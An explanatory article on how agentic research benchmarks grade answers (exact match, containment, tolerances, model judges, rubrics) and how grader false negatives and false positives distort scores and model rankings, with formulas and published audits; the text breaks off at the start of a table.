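# Exact-Match and Rubric Grading in Agentic Research Benchmarks, and How Correct Answers Come to Be Marked Wrong

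## How an agent's research answer is graded

An agentic research benchmark is a set of tasks in which an AI system, called an agent, uses tools over many steps to find, analyse or reproduce something. The agent might search the web for an obscure fact, reanalyse a biological dataset, or run a paper's code to reproduce its main result. It returns free text, sometimes with files attached, and a grader converts that text into a numerical score.

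Grading an agent's answer takes judgement, unlike comparing two letters on a multiple-choice test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names complicated task set-ups and unstructured outcomes (text, code, edited files) as two features that make agentic benchmarks hard to grade rigorously. Length adds to the difficulty. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies "deep research" agents, which write reports from many web sources, and puts their output at 5,000 to more than 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many different reports can be valid responses to the same task, and the sources behind them change over time.

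Even a short answer can depend on a choice that the task left open. Phylo, which sells a biology agent and so has an interest in the matter, examined why agents failed questions on BixBench, a benchmark of bioinformatics analyses. According to its *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), some questions did not specify whether "benign" included "likely benign", or which of two standard methods to use when testing for enriched biological pathways. Two competent analysts could choose differently and get different results, but the answer key contains only one.

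### From task text to score

Grading has five steps, and a correct answer can be marked wrong because of a problem at any of them. First, an author writes the task. Second, the same author stores a reference answer. Third, the agent responds, and a program extracts its final answer. Fourth, a grader compares that answer with the reference. Fifth, the verdict becomes a score, which the benchmark's operators average with the scores from other tasks.

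The following invented example applies to all the methods below. Suppose a task supplies a small language model and asks which of its attention heads copies names from earlier in a sentence. A model of this kind is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word to another. The task's author counts from zero and stores "layer 9, head 6" as the answer. The agent finds the same head but counts from one, so it writes "the seventh head of the tenth layer". The agent's answer is correct because it differs from the stored one only in surface form, meaning the wording, notation, units or numbering used to express an answer.

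Benchmark designers try to limit in advance how an answer can be written. In *GAIA* (2023), a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, every question has one correct answer, normally a few words, a number or a comma-separated list, and a prompt tells the agent which format to use. Extraction then depends on the agent following that prompt. *Standard Scorers* describes two extraction tools in Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute. One looks for the marker "ANSWER:" and takes the letter, word or line that follows; the other searches the response for a pattern, such as a run of digits. If the marker or pattern is missing, the response is marked "incorrect" and, under Inspect's *Scoring Policy*, still counts in the denominator of the final score. For example, a search for digits would find none in "the seventh head of the tenth layer", so the agent would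 get zero without its answer being compared with the reference. The software does log the reason as an invalid format, so a later reader can find such cases.

### Matching text and numbers

Exact match accepts a response only if it equals the reference answer as a string. Graders usually apply normalisation first, an automatic clean-up that removes differences of case, punctuation and articles. The method is very common. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 40.7% used nothing else. (Their sample covers language-model benchmarks of every sort, and the share among agentic research benchmarks may well be different.)

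Normalisation fixes "Layer 9, Head 6." but not the agent's ordinals. An author can store several acceptable forms, and Inspect will accept a match with any of them, but the list covers only the forms its author thought of. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents an OpenAI benchmark of science problems, includes a sample chemistry problem that gives one compound as two machine-readable structure codes and the systematic name furan-2-carbaldehyde. Most chemists call the compound furfural, which is not listed, so a string comparison would reject it.

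Containment matching is looser than exact matching. It accepts a response if the reference answer, or a listed alternative, appears anywhere in it. In one GAIA task, the reference answer was "THE CASTLE" and an agent gave the full screenplay heading, "INT. THE CASTLE - DAY". Exact matching rejects this response for its two extra words, while containment matching accepts it. *MCP-Flow* (2025) reports that the grading model's verdict was uncertain because the format did not match, and that the researchers then checked by hand whether the response contained the reference answer and accepted it.

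A third kind of text comparison gives credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the response's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the response, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean. The table applies the three rules to four invented answers, ignoring punctuation and articles.

| Agent's answer | In fact | Exact match | Containment | F1 |
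|---|---|---|---|---|
| the seventh head of the tenth layer | correct | rejects | rejects | 0.44 |
| it is layer 9, head 6, counting from zero | correct | rejects | accepts | 0.62 |
| layer 9, head 7 | wrong | rejects | rejects | 0.75 |
| not layer 9, head 6 | wrong | rejects | accepts | 0.89 |

On F1, both wrong answers score higher than both correct ones. Containment accepts the denial in the last row, and it would also accept an answer that listed every head in the model. Zhu and colleagues tell benchmark builders to guard against both denials and answers that list every possibility.

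Numerical answers are usually graded with a tolerance, the range around the reference within which a response counts as correct. With a response a and a reference r, an absolute tolerance t accepts when |a − r| ≤ t, and a relative tolerance p accepts when |a − r| ≤ p × |r|. Without a tolerance, an agent can fail just by rounding. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions a grader that penalised "96.12" when the reference was "96.124991…". The difference is about 0.005% of the reference, so almost any tolerance would have accepted the answer. Units can also cause correct answers to fail. Inspect strips currency signs and thousands separators before it compares numbers but keeps the percent sign, since "60%" could mean 60 or 0.6. An answer of "60%" therefore fails against a reference of 60 unless the author has listed both forms.

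A numerical tolerance suits measurements but not labels, because layer 9 and layer 10 are different parts of a model even though their numbers are close. If the invented task allowed a margin of one on each number, the grader would accept "layer 10, head 7", but it would also accept "layer 8, head 5", which is wrong whether counting starts at zero or one.

### Judging meaning

An equivalence judge is a language model that checks whether a response means the same as the reference answer. It receives the task, the reference, the response and instructions, and ends its output with a machine-readable grade. If the agent answers with the tenth layer and seventh head, and the reference is layer 9, head 6, the judge has to recognize that the agent counted from one and subtract one from each number. A capable model can do this and pass the correct answer.

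Suppose the agent answers "layer 10, head 7". This is the right head if the agent counted from one, but a different head in the next layer up if it counted from zero. The answer doesn't show which numbering the agent used, so a judge will sometimes accept a wrong answer if it allows for either numbering, or reject a right one if it doesn't. A better judge does not help much, because it would lack the same information. The task text could specify "count from zero". The agent's transcript, the full record of its tool calls and intermediate results, could also resolve the ambiguity, since the agent's code would show how it indexed the layers. By default, though, Inspect gives a judge the original task and the response without the rest of the conversation.

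Terminology raises the same problem. In a second invented case, the reference answer is TP53, the symbol of a human gene, and the agent answers "p53", the name of the protein that the gene encodes. Exact match and containment both fail this answer, though containment would pass it if the reference were "p53" and the response "TP53", because the longer string includes the shorter. A fuzzy matcher that allows a one-character difference accepts "p53", but it also accepts "TP63", the symbol of another gene. A judge with some knowledge of biology can tell these apart, but whether "p53" deserves credit depends on the question. If the question was which gene carries a mutation, the agent has identified it. But if the question was whether the gene's transcript or its protein became more abundant, the two names refer to different findings, and a judge that treats them as synonyms grades the answer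 incorrectly.

### Rubrics

A single stored answer cannot cover a long report, so a rubric replaces it with a list of criteria. The grader judges each criterion separately, then adds up a partial-credit score. In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, for example, people wrote between 20 and 43 criteria for each task and gave each a weight from −5 to +5, with negative weights for faults such as a factual error. The grader's verdict on each criterion is satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). The score is the sum of weight times verdict over all the criteria, divided by the sum of the positive weights. For a binary version, Sharma and colleagues count "partially satisfied" as not satisfied.

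For the invented task, a rubric might read: identifies layer 9, head 6 (weight 5); supports the finding by switching the head off and observing the result (3); reports the size of the effect (2); names a head that plays no part (−4). An agent that meets the first two criteria, earns one point for a vague report of the effect size, and makes no false claim scores (5 + 3 + 1) / 10, or 0.9. A grader that takes the ordinals at face value marks the first criterion as unmet, and the score drops to 0.4. The grader may also conclude that the agent named the wrong head, which triggers the negative criterion and brings the score to zero. Under a rubric, a correct answer can therefore still lose points because of its surface form, and a single misreading can count twice.

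Many benchmarks then turn the partial score back into a pass or a fail. Wang and colleagues use ten-point rubrics and count seven or more points as a success. With that threshold, the example passes at 0.9 and fails at 0.4. It would also fail if the grader marked the location "partially satisfied", which gives 0.65.

Rubrics can err in the agent's favour too. Sharma and colleagues label criteria with weights of 4 or 5 in either direction as mandatory, but their formula doesn't fail an answer for violating one. An agent that ran a careful experiment and reported its size exactly but failed to identify the head would still get half the points on the invented rubric. They acknowledge a similar problem, that an overall score of 60% might conceal dangerous gaps in the core requirements or only a lack of polish.

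In another design, one unmet requirement can cap the whole score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines a rubric as a set of discrete scoring levels with explicit criteria for each, whereas Sharma and colleagues use a list of separate points. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, in *Long-Form Tasks*, used both forms at the UK AI Security Institute to grade laboratory instructions written by language models. On their ladder from 0 to 10, each level adds to the requirements of the levels below it, and the grader stops at the first unmet requirement. Two answers that lack the same early component both get 2, even if one would otherwise have reached 8. To tell such answers apart, the grader also awards points for each requirement separately. The ladder guards better against a fluent answer that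 omits a necessary step, but a grader that wrongly rejects one early requirement removes all the credit above it. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink also warn that a valid approach the rubric does not list will get a low score, and that listing every valid approach takes experts a great deal of time.

Some rubrics also grade the work behind the final answer, and practitioners disagree about whether they should. Phylo wants graders to score the trace, the record of the analysis, because otherwise a sound analysis that uses an unexpected but reasonable statistical method gets the same zero as a hopeless one. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because it has found that agents regularly discover valid routes the designers had not foreseen. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Anthropic objects to checks that demand a fixed sequence of steps,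 while Phylo's criteria assess whether the chosen method was appropriate. A criterion on method is safe to the extent that it allows other good methods.

### The criterion and the grader

How the author writes a criterion (as a fixed answer or a rubric) is a separate choice from who applies it (a program, a model or a person). People often confuse the two when they speak of "exact match versus a model judge", or use "rubric grading" to mean grading by a language model. Wang and colleagues use short fixed answers for one half of their benchmark and rubrics for the other, and a language model grades both. In the castle case, people applied a fixed answer by hand. Sharma and colleagues had nine human annotators apply the same rubrics as their model graders, to see how far the verdicts agreed. A program can also apply a rubric if it can test each criterion, such as whether a file exists or a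 calculation runs.

If a correct answer is marked wrong, the fault may lie in the reference answer or the rubric, and then replacing the model grader with a person may change nothing. Pencharz and colleagues recruited experts who followed the text of the rubric and did not use their own discretion. A person grading this way will reproduce the rubric's mistakes. If the criterion is sound but the grader misread the response, a second grader using the same criterion has a fair chance of catching the error.

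Designers also combine graders, usually to save money. Inspect supports a cascade that tries a string match first and calls a model only when the match fails. The model can accept correct answers that the string match rejected, but the cascade can't reverse the string match's acceptance of a wrong answer. The documentation leaves users to ensure that the early stages make no such errors. Exact match is a reasonable first stage under that condition, but containment is risky because it can accept a wrong answer that includes the correct string, as it did with "not layer 9, head 6".

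### Wrong grades and unstable grades

A grader can mark a correct answer wrong, which is a false negative, or mark a wrong answer correct, which is a false positive. Zhu and colleagues say a benchmark has outcome validity when an agent gets a positive result if and only if it succeeds at the task, so both kinds of error undermine outcome validity. The effect of these errors on a benchmark's overall score depends on how many correct and incorrect answers there are to misgrade.

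Not everyone would call the rejected ordinals a false negative. Zhu and colleagues note that users often prescribe a format, and they treat failure to follow it as a true failure. That is fair only if the task description states the format, because otherwise the agent could not have known the rule. Anthropic likewise says that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. Even a stated format makes the score harder to interpret, since a score presented as research ability then partly measures formatting. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries, so that readers can distinguish it from research ability.

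A grader is reliable if it always gives the same answer the same grade, and valid if that grade is right. Exact match is perfectly reliable, but it wrongly rejects "the seventh head of the tenth layer" every time. A model judge that accepts the phrase in seven runs out of ten is less reliable but more often right about this answer.

Repeated grading and voting make grades more consistent, but they don't correct errors that every run or model shares. Pencharz and colleagues run their grader ten times on each answer and report the median, which removes the occasional stray grade. Inspect can poll a panel of models and require more than half of them to agree. If every model on the panel interprets "layer 10, head 7" as counting from one, the vote will be unanimous even if that is wrong. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities, therefore makes validation by people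 a separate requirement, even when model judges agree.

Evidence of validity has to come from outside the grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The sample needs to be representative because its makeup determines which errors the check can find. Pencharz and colleagues sent their experts only answers that the grader had already judged feasible. That was sensible because they wanted to know whether models could produce workable protocols, and it can reveal false positives. Finding good protocols that the grader rejected would require someone to read the rejected answers too.

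## What grading errors do to a benchmark score

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and answers 600 of them correctly. The grader passes 90% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones, so it records 540 + 20 = 560 passes. The leaderboard then shows 56% for an agent that is right 60% of the time. In symbols,

A = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Here A is the observed score, p is the true share of correct answers, s is the chance that a correct answer passes, and f is the chance that a wrong answer passes (the false-positive rate). The false-negative rate is 1 − s. Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

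Passing wrong answers raises the score, and failing correct ones lowers it. If a grader passes a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, the two effects cancel when the agent's true accuracy p equals f / (f + 1 − s). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, for which they cancel at p = 0.75. The judge's scores are too high for agents below that accuracy and too low for agents above it. A grader that never passes a wrong answer (f = 0) gives every agent a score that is too low by (1 − s)·p.

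### Working back to the true share

The equation can also be written A = f + (s − f)·p, which gives

p = (A − f) / (s − f)

For the agent above, (0.56 − 0.05) / 0.85 gives 0.60. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. It requires s and f to differ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states explicitly. If they are equal, the grader passes right and wrong answers equally often, and its score provides no information about p.

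Nobody knows s and f in advance, so Lee and colleagues estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. The estimate of s is the judge's pass rate on answers people called correct, and the estimate of f is its pass rate on answers they called wrong. An auditor who rereads only the failures can count the correct answers among them but learns nothing about f. The method also assumes the human labels are correct, so if the people follow a faulty answer key, its errors carry over into the corrected score.

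Estimating s and f adds uncertainty of its own. With n graded tasks, m₁ correct calibration answers and m₀ wrong ones, the approximate variance of the corrected score is

[A(1 − A)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

For a score of 76% on 500 tasks, with s = 0.95 and f = 0.05 each estimated from 100 answers, the corrected score is about 79%, with a 95% margin of 5.7 points either way. If s and f were known exactly, the margin would be 4.2 points. A poor grader is hard to correct for because the variance formula divides by (s − f)², so halving s − f quadruples the variance even if nothing else changes.

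### Gaps between models

If the grader has the same s and f for two models, the false-positive term drops out when one score is subtracted from the other:

A₁ − A₂ = (s − f)·(p₁ − p₂)

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *Balanced Accuracy* and recommend choosing judges by s − f, known as Youden's J. With s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, two models with true scores of 80% and 70% would receive 73% and 64.5%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 8.5 points. The ranking stays the same, but a simple comparison of the two percentages would need roughly 60% more tasks to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

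Two graders can therefore give agents different scores but rank them in the same order. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from a different model family ranked the agents identically but scored them about 11.5 points higher. A higher s, a higher f or both could cause such a rise, and we can't determine which from the scores alone.

Grading errors can distort comparisons between models when s, the share of correct answers that pass, differs between them. Suppose two models both answer 80% of tasks correctly and the grader never passes a wrong answer. The first model usually writes "layer 9, head 6", as the reference does, and 95% of its correct answers pass. The second usually writes "the seventh head of the tenth layer", and only 80% of its correct answers pass. They score 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% and 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. The 12-point gap comes entirely from how they phrase their answers. Even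 if the second model answered 85% of tasks correctly, it would score only 68% and rank below the first.

A significance test would not catch this, because it accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks and assumes that the verdicts are right. With 500 tasks per model, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so a 12-point gap looks highly significant, and adding tasks only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Even such tests are uncommon. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

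Something close to this invented case happened in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check the grading of six benchmarks. One of them, PHYBench, uses a rule-based grader that measures how many edits separate two formulas. The grader gave zero credit to P/(3√6) for the tension in a rope because the reference was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Under the original grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 scored 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5%. After correction, they scored 89.9%, 87.6% and 90.2%. The spread shrank from 20 points to less than 3, and the last-place model moved to first. The corrected run also left out 13 of the 100 questions as flawed and used a prompt and a judge adapted from another benchmark, so better grading may not explain the whole change. If the original grader had no false positives,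 dividing each old score by the new one puts s at very roughly 0.52, 0.45 and 0.29 for the three models.

Correcting the scores with a single pair of error rates can increase the error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions whose correct answers were known. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's s − f was about 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Applying the inversion with shared error rates moved the estimate further from the truth, to 33 points behind. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed most of that bias, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, because the formula can't make up for a judge that barely distinguishes right from wrong answers for one of the models.

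### Why false negatives surface late

An agent that rarely succeeds gives the grader few correct answers to reject. The share of recorded failures that are really correct answers is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table shows the results over 1,000 tasks when the grader passes 90% of correct answers and no wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a study in which rule-based checkers accepted between 86% and 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, so this value of s is not pessimistic.

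| True share correct | Observed score | Real failures | False negatives | False negatives as a share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 800 | 20 | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 200 | 80 | 29% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 50 | 95 | 66% |

The grader's error rate is the same in every row. When an agent's true accuracy is 20%, a researcher who reads 20 random failures has about a 61% chance of finding no false negatives, and could reasonably conclude that the grading works. At 95% accuracy, a sample of the same size should contain about 13 false negatives. A benchmark can therefore pass its checks at launch and turn out to be badly graded once agents improve, as happened with CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published computational results.

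The observed score also can't exceed s, so here even a perfect agent gets 90%. Between the last two rows, the agent's real failures fall by three quarters, but its recorded failures fall by only about half. From the scores alone, the agent appears to be reaching the limits of its ability.

In Ansari and colleagues' audit, physicists examined 56 PHYBench questions on which the original grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed 40 to the grader, 13 to a faulty question or reference answer, and only 3 to the model. Because the grader had rejected every attempt, these questions could not reveal any false positives.

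The table holds s fixed as agents improve, which may be optimistic. Gupta and Joshi describe an automatic checker that, working without a reference answer, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a benchmark's grader also rejects more correct answers on harder tasks, s will fall as p rises, because stronger agents will solve more of those tasks.

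### Errors inside a rubric

A rubric spreads the risk over many verdicts. With weights wᵢ and verdicts vᵢ, the partial-credit score described earlier is

S = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with only the positive weights in the denominator

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains that the maximum score excludes negative weights because the best possible answer has none of the faults they penalize. An answer with enough of these faults can score below zero.

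Suppose a rubric has 25 criteria of equal weight, and the grader gets each verdict wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the score is then √(0.1 × 0.9 / 25) = 0.06, or 6 points. A single pass-or-fail verdict with the same error rate has a standard deviation of 30 points. Errors average out less when a rubric is shorter or its weights are unequal. *Autorubric* (2026) describes ResearcherBench, a benchmark of AI research questions with an average of 14.3 criteria per question and weights from 1 to 3. At the same error rate, the score on a typical question would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. If errors were also independent across questions, the average score over all 65 would have a standard deviation of only about one point.

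Averaging over many criteria reduces the scatter in a score but not the bias. If the grader misjudges 10% of met criteria and 10% of unmet ones, an answer that meets 80% of the criteria gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% on average, however long the rubric is. The calculation is the misclassification formula applied to criteria instead of tasks.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent when several criteria depend on the same term or number. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial search tasks, includes a rubric for a question about Meta's share of American social media advertising. The rubric gives 30 points for four quarterly revenue figures, 10 for their sum, 10 for the percentage calculated from it and 10 for reporting that percentage. If an agent used a different but defensible definition of revenue, a literal grader could withhold these 60 points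 out of 100 over one disagreement. To prevent this, the benchmark's experts record acceptable alternative sources, equivalent definitions and tolerances.

If the errors on different criteria have an average correlation r, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)·r, where n is the number of criteria. With 25 criteria and r = 0.25, the 6 points become 16, and adding more criteria with the same correlation would never bring the figure below 15. Correlations of this size are plausible. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found an average correlation of 0.264 between the scores a judge gave for different qualities of an essay, after allowing for how good the essay was, though this figure depends heavily on how the judges' scores are calibrated. A grader that misreads a disputed term may also do so in every criterion that mentions it, so the resulting errors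 may not be random.

A pass threshold magnifies the effect of small grading errors on answers near it. In the earlier rubric of 25 equal criteria with independent 10% errors, a pass mark of 70% requires 18 criteria. An answer that truly meets 23 criteria fails about 2% of the time. One that meets 19 should also pass but fails about 42% of the time, while one that meets only 16 passes about 6% of the time. Near the threshold, wrongful failures are more likely than wrongful passes because most of an answer's criteria are met, which leaves more of them to be wrongly marked as unmet. The right threshold also depends on the grader, so *Benchmark Factory* calls for recalibration whenever the grader changes.

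The strictest threshold requires an answer to meet every criterion. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a desktop computer, reports such a "perfect" score next to the weighted sum. A flawless answer passes only if the grader makes no mistake on any of the n criteria, which has probability (1 − e)ⁿ when each verdict is wrong with probability e. For 25 criteria, that is 7% at a 10% error rate and 78% at a 1% error rate. Even without grading errors, the choice between giving partial credit and requiring every criterion can change which model leads. On *FinFIRST*, Claude Opus 5 had the highest partial-credit score, 87.59%, while GPT-5.6-Sol met every criterion on the largest share of tasks, 71.54%.

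### What agreement between graders measures

Benchmark designers often defend a grader by showing that it agrees with another grader, usually a person. Raw agreement is misleading when most answers pass, because two graders who passed 95% of answers at random would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of answers on which the graders agree. Pₑ is the share expected by chance, which is a·b + (1 − a)·(1 − b) if the graders pass shares a and b of the answers. Consider two graders and 200 answers:

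| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 185 | 5 |
| First grader fails | 5 | 5 |

The two graders agreed on 190 of 200 answers, or 95%. Each passed 95% of the answers, so the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is 0.045 / 0.095 = 0.47. The low value reflects real disagreement about which answers should fail, since each grader failed ten answers but only five were the same. If each had passed half the answers, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

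Kappa therefore depends on how often the agents are correct as well as on the graders, so it means little without the pass rates. Two graders with s = 0.95, f = 0.05 and independent errors have a kappa of 0.81 when half the answers are correct and 0.45 when 95% are. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots this effect and shows it becoming evident when about 60% of cases fall in one category.

Rubric scores are numbers, and for numbers the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define it as a ratio of variances:

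ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + unwanted variance)

With k grades for each answer, the simplest estimate is (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)·W), where W is the variance among an answer's grades, averaged over all answers, and B is k times the variance of the answers' mean grades.

The consistency version of the intraclass correlation (ICC) ignores a constant difference between graders, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error. Suppose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 20 points (variance 400), random grading noise has a standard deviation of 10 (variance 100), and one of two graders is on average 20 points harsher, which adds a variance of 200. The consistency ICC is 400/500 = 0.80, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 400/700 = 0.57. Consistency is enough for ranking answers, but a fixed pass mark needs absolute agreement. Like kappa, the ICC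 depends on the sample. If the answers differed in quality by a standard deviation of only 5 points, the consistency ICC of the same graders would be 0.20.

Two graders can also agree perfectly and both be wrong. Two exact-match programs with the same stored answers have a kappa of 1, even if they both reject many correct answers. Estimating s and f requires measuring agreement with a gold standard, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* distinguishes from agreement between two raters.

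Language-model judges share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three language models and two classifier-like graders on sets of answers that people had already graded. On all seven sets that used graded scales, the automatic graders agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Unstated conventions among the human raters could explain part of this difference. But when one of the classifiers was most confident but wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its verdict, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

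Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much shared errors reduce the value of adding judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation r, their votes are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)·r) independent ones. The denominator is the same factor that inflates a rubric's variance. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten other judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes, and that varying the model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors.

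## Controlled tests of string matchers and equivalence judges

A grader passes a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. Measuring s and f requires answers whose correctness has been established without using that grader. Most such measurements come from research on reinforcement learning, where a program compares a model's final answer with a reference during training and rewards the model if the two match. Many benchmarks use the same programs to compute their scores.

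### Rewrites that are correct by construction

Changing only the form of a reference answer produces a test case whose right verdict is known. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers, about 3,000 from mathematics datasets and 2,000 generated for the test. Some transformations preserve the meaning, such as adding a full stop or typesetting a fraction with a different command. A checker that rejects the result has produced a false negative, which no person or model has to confirm. Others change the meaning, such as adding one to a whole number, and a checker that accepts the result has produced a false positive.

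The test covered four checkers. One is a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project. Another is a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then algebra. The other two are settings of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library. The default reads formulas written in LaTeX, and the other reads only plain expressions.

| Checker | Accepted, among forms it claims to handle | Accepted, among all 31,266 rewrites |
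|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

The middle column shows Xin's main result. Each checker was tested only on the kinds of answer it is said to handle, so the number of rewrites ranged from 22,953 to 31,266 per checker, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. The right-hand column compares all four checkers on the same rewrites by adding the results Xin lists separately for the other kinds of answer. The normaliser no longer leads in this comparison, because it rejected every answer in set notation and every unreduced fraction.

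Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting, which accepts a typeset one-half but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. A benchmark that trims stray characters when it extracts the answer would avoid most of these failures. Math-Verify's two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so readers cannot reproduce a paper's scores if it names the library but not the setting.

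The cascade failed differently. It returned no verdict on the 12.7% of rewrites that its parser could not read, and it judged all the others correctly. If the benchmark's software scores a missing verdict as zero, the agent still loses the point, but the remedy is a better parser rather than a looser comparison.

The cascade also accepted some wrong answers. It allows a relative tolerance of 0.0001, which equals one when the reference is 10,000. Xin found that it rejected all off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when the reference was 10,000 or more. That tolerance may suit a measured voltage, but it is wrong for a count. For example, an agent that reports 12,346 DNA sequences would pass when the correct number is 12,345.

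Some answer forms, such as a trailing unit or an introductory phrase, are correct only if the benchmark allows them, and Xin did not count rejecting them as an error. Three of the checkers accepted only 28.2%, 39.6% and 48.9% of correct answers that began with "The answer is".

These percentages do not estimate s for a real model, because models do not write all 43 variations equally often. For example, a model that never ends its answer with a full stop loses no points when a checker rejects full stops. The percentages also depend on the mix of reference answers. Without the generated ones, the four acceptance rates range from 57.5% to 88.3%.

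### Answers that models wrote

To estimate s for real answers, researchers must decide which ones are correct, and at this scale they have mostly used another language model to do so. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 model-written answers to each of four sets of mathematics problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compared each answer with the reference, and its label counted as the truth. Two people then checked 1,000 labels, 200 of them from a set of general science questions, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa 0.93). They used the same instructions and reference answers as GPT-4o, so their check supports its judgement of equivalence but not the accuracy of the answer key.

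These tests measure a grader's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepts, which is s. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. On mathematics, precision was at least 0.99 on every set. Recall averaged 0.86 for the simplest checker, which mostly compares strings, and 0.92 and 0.93 for two that parse formulas. On general science, precision stayed at 0.98 or above, but recall fell to 0.35 for the string-based checker and to 0.58 and 0.47 for the other two. An answer that passed one of these checkers was therefore nearly always correct, but on science questions a fail was only weak evidence that an answer was wrong.

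Two of the rejected answers illustrate the problem. In one, the reference was π/4 and the model answered 45°. To match these, a checker must identify that the question asks for an angle and that one of the answers is in degrees. In the other, the reference was the number of ways to choose four items from n, written as a single symbol, and the model gave the formula n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. A checker can match these using algebra, but only if it can parse the symbol.

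Recall was also lower for stronger models. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 0.92, well below the weaker models in the test. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the hard problems, which only strong models solve and whose answers are hard to match with rules. This is direct evidence that s can fall as agents improve.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. A rule-based checker called Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 answers that followed the required format. Two other language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Grok 3 mini, then re-examined the rejected answers and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct.

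The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, but the paper's abstract wrongly presents it as a share of all the model's responses. The 87,000 are less than 9% of the more than one million responses. Xu and colleagues read 200 of the 87,000 themselves and found one mistake. They did not check the answers that one or both models had rejected, so any correct answers among those were not counted.

Xu and colleagues sorted the causes into seven classes and had Grok 3 mini assign the cases to them. Language differences were the most common cause, followed by formatting and then notation. The table gives one of their examples for each class.

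| Class | Reference answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
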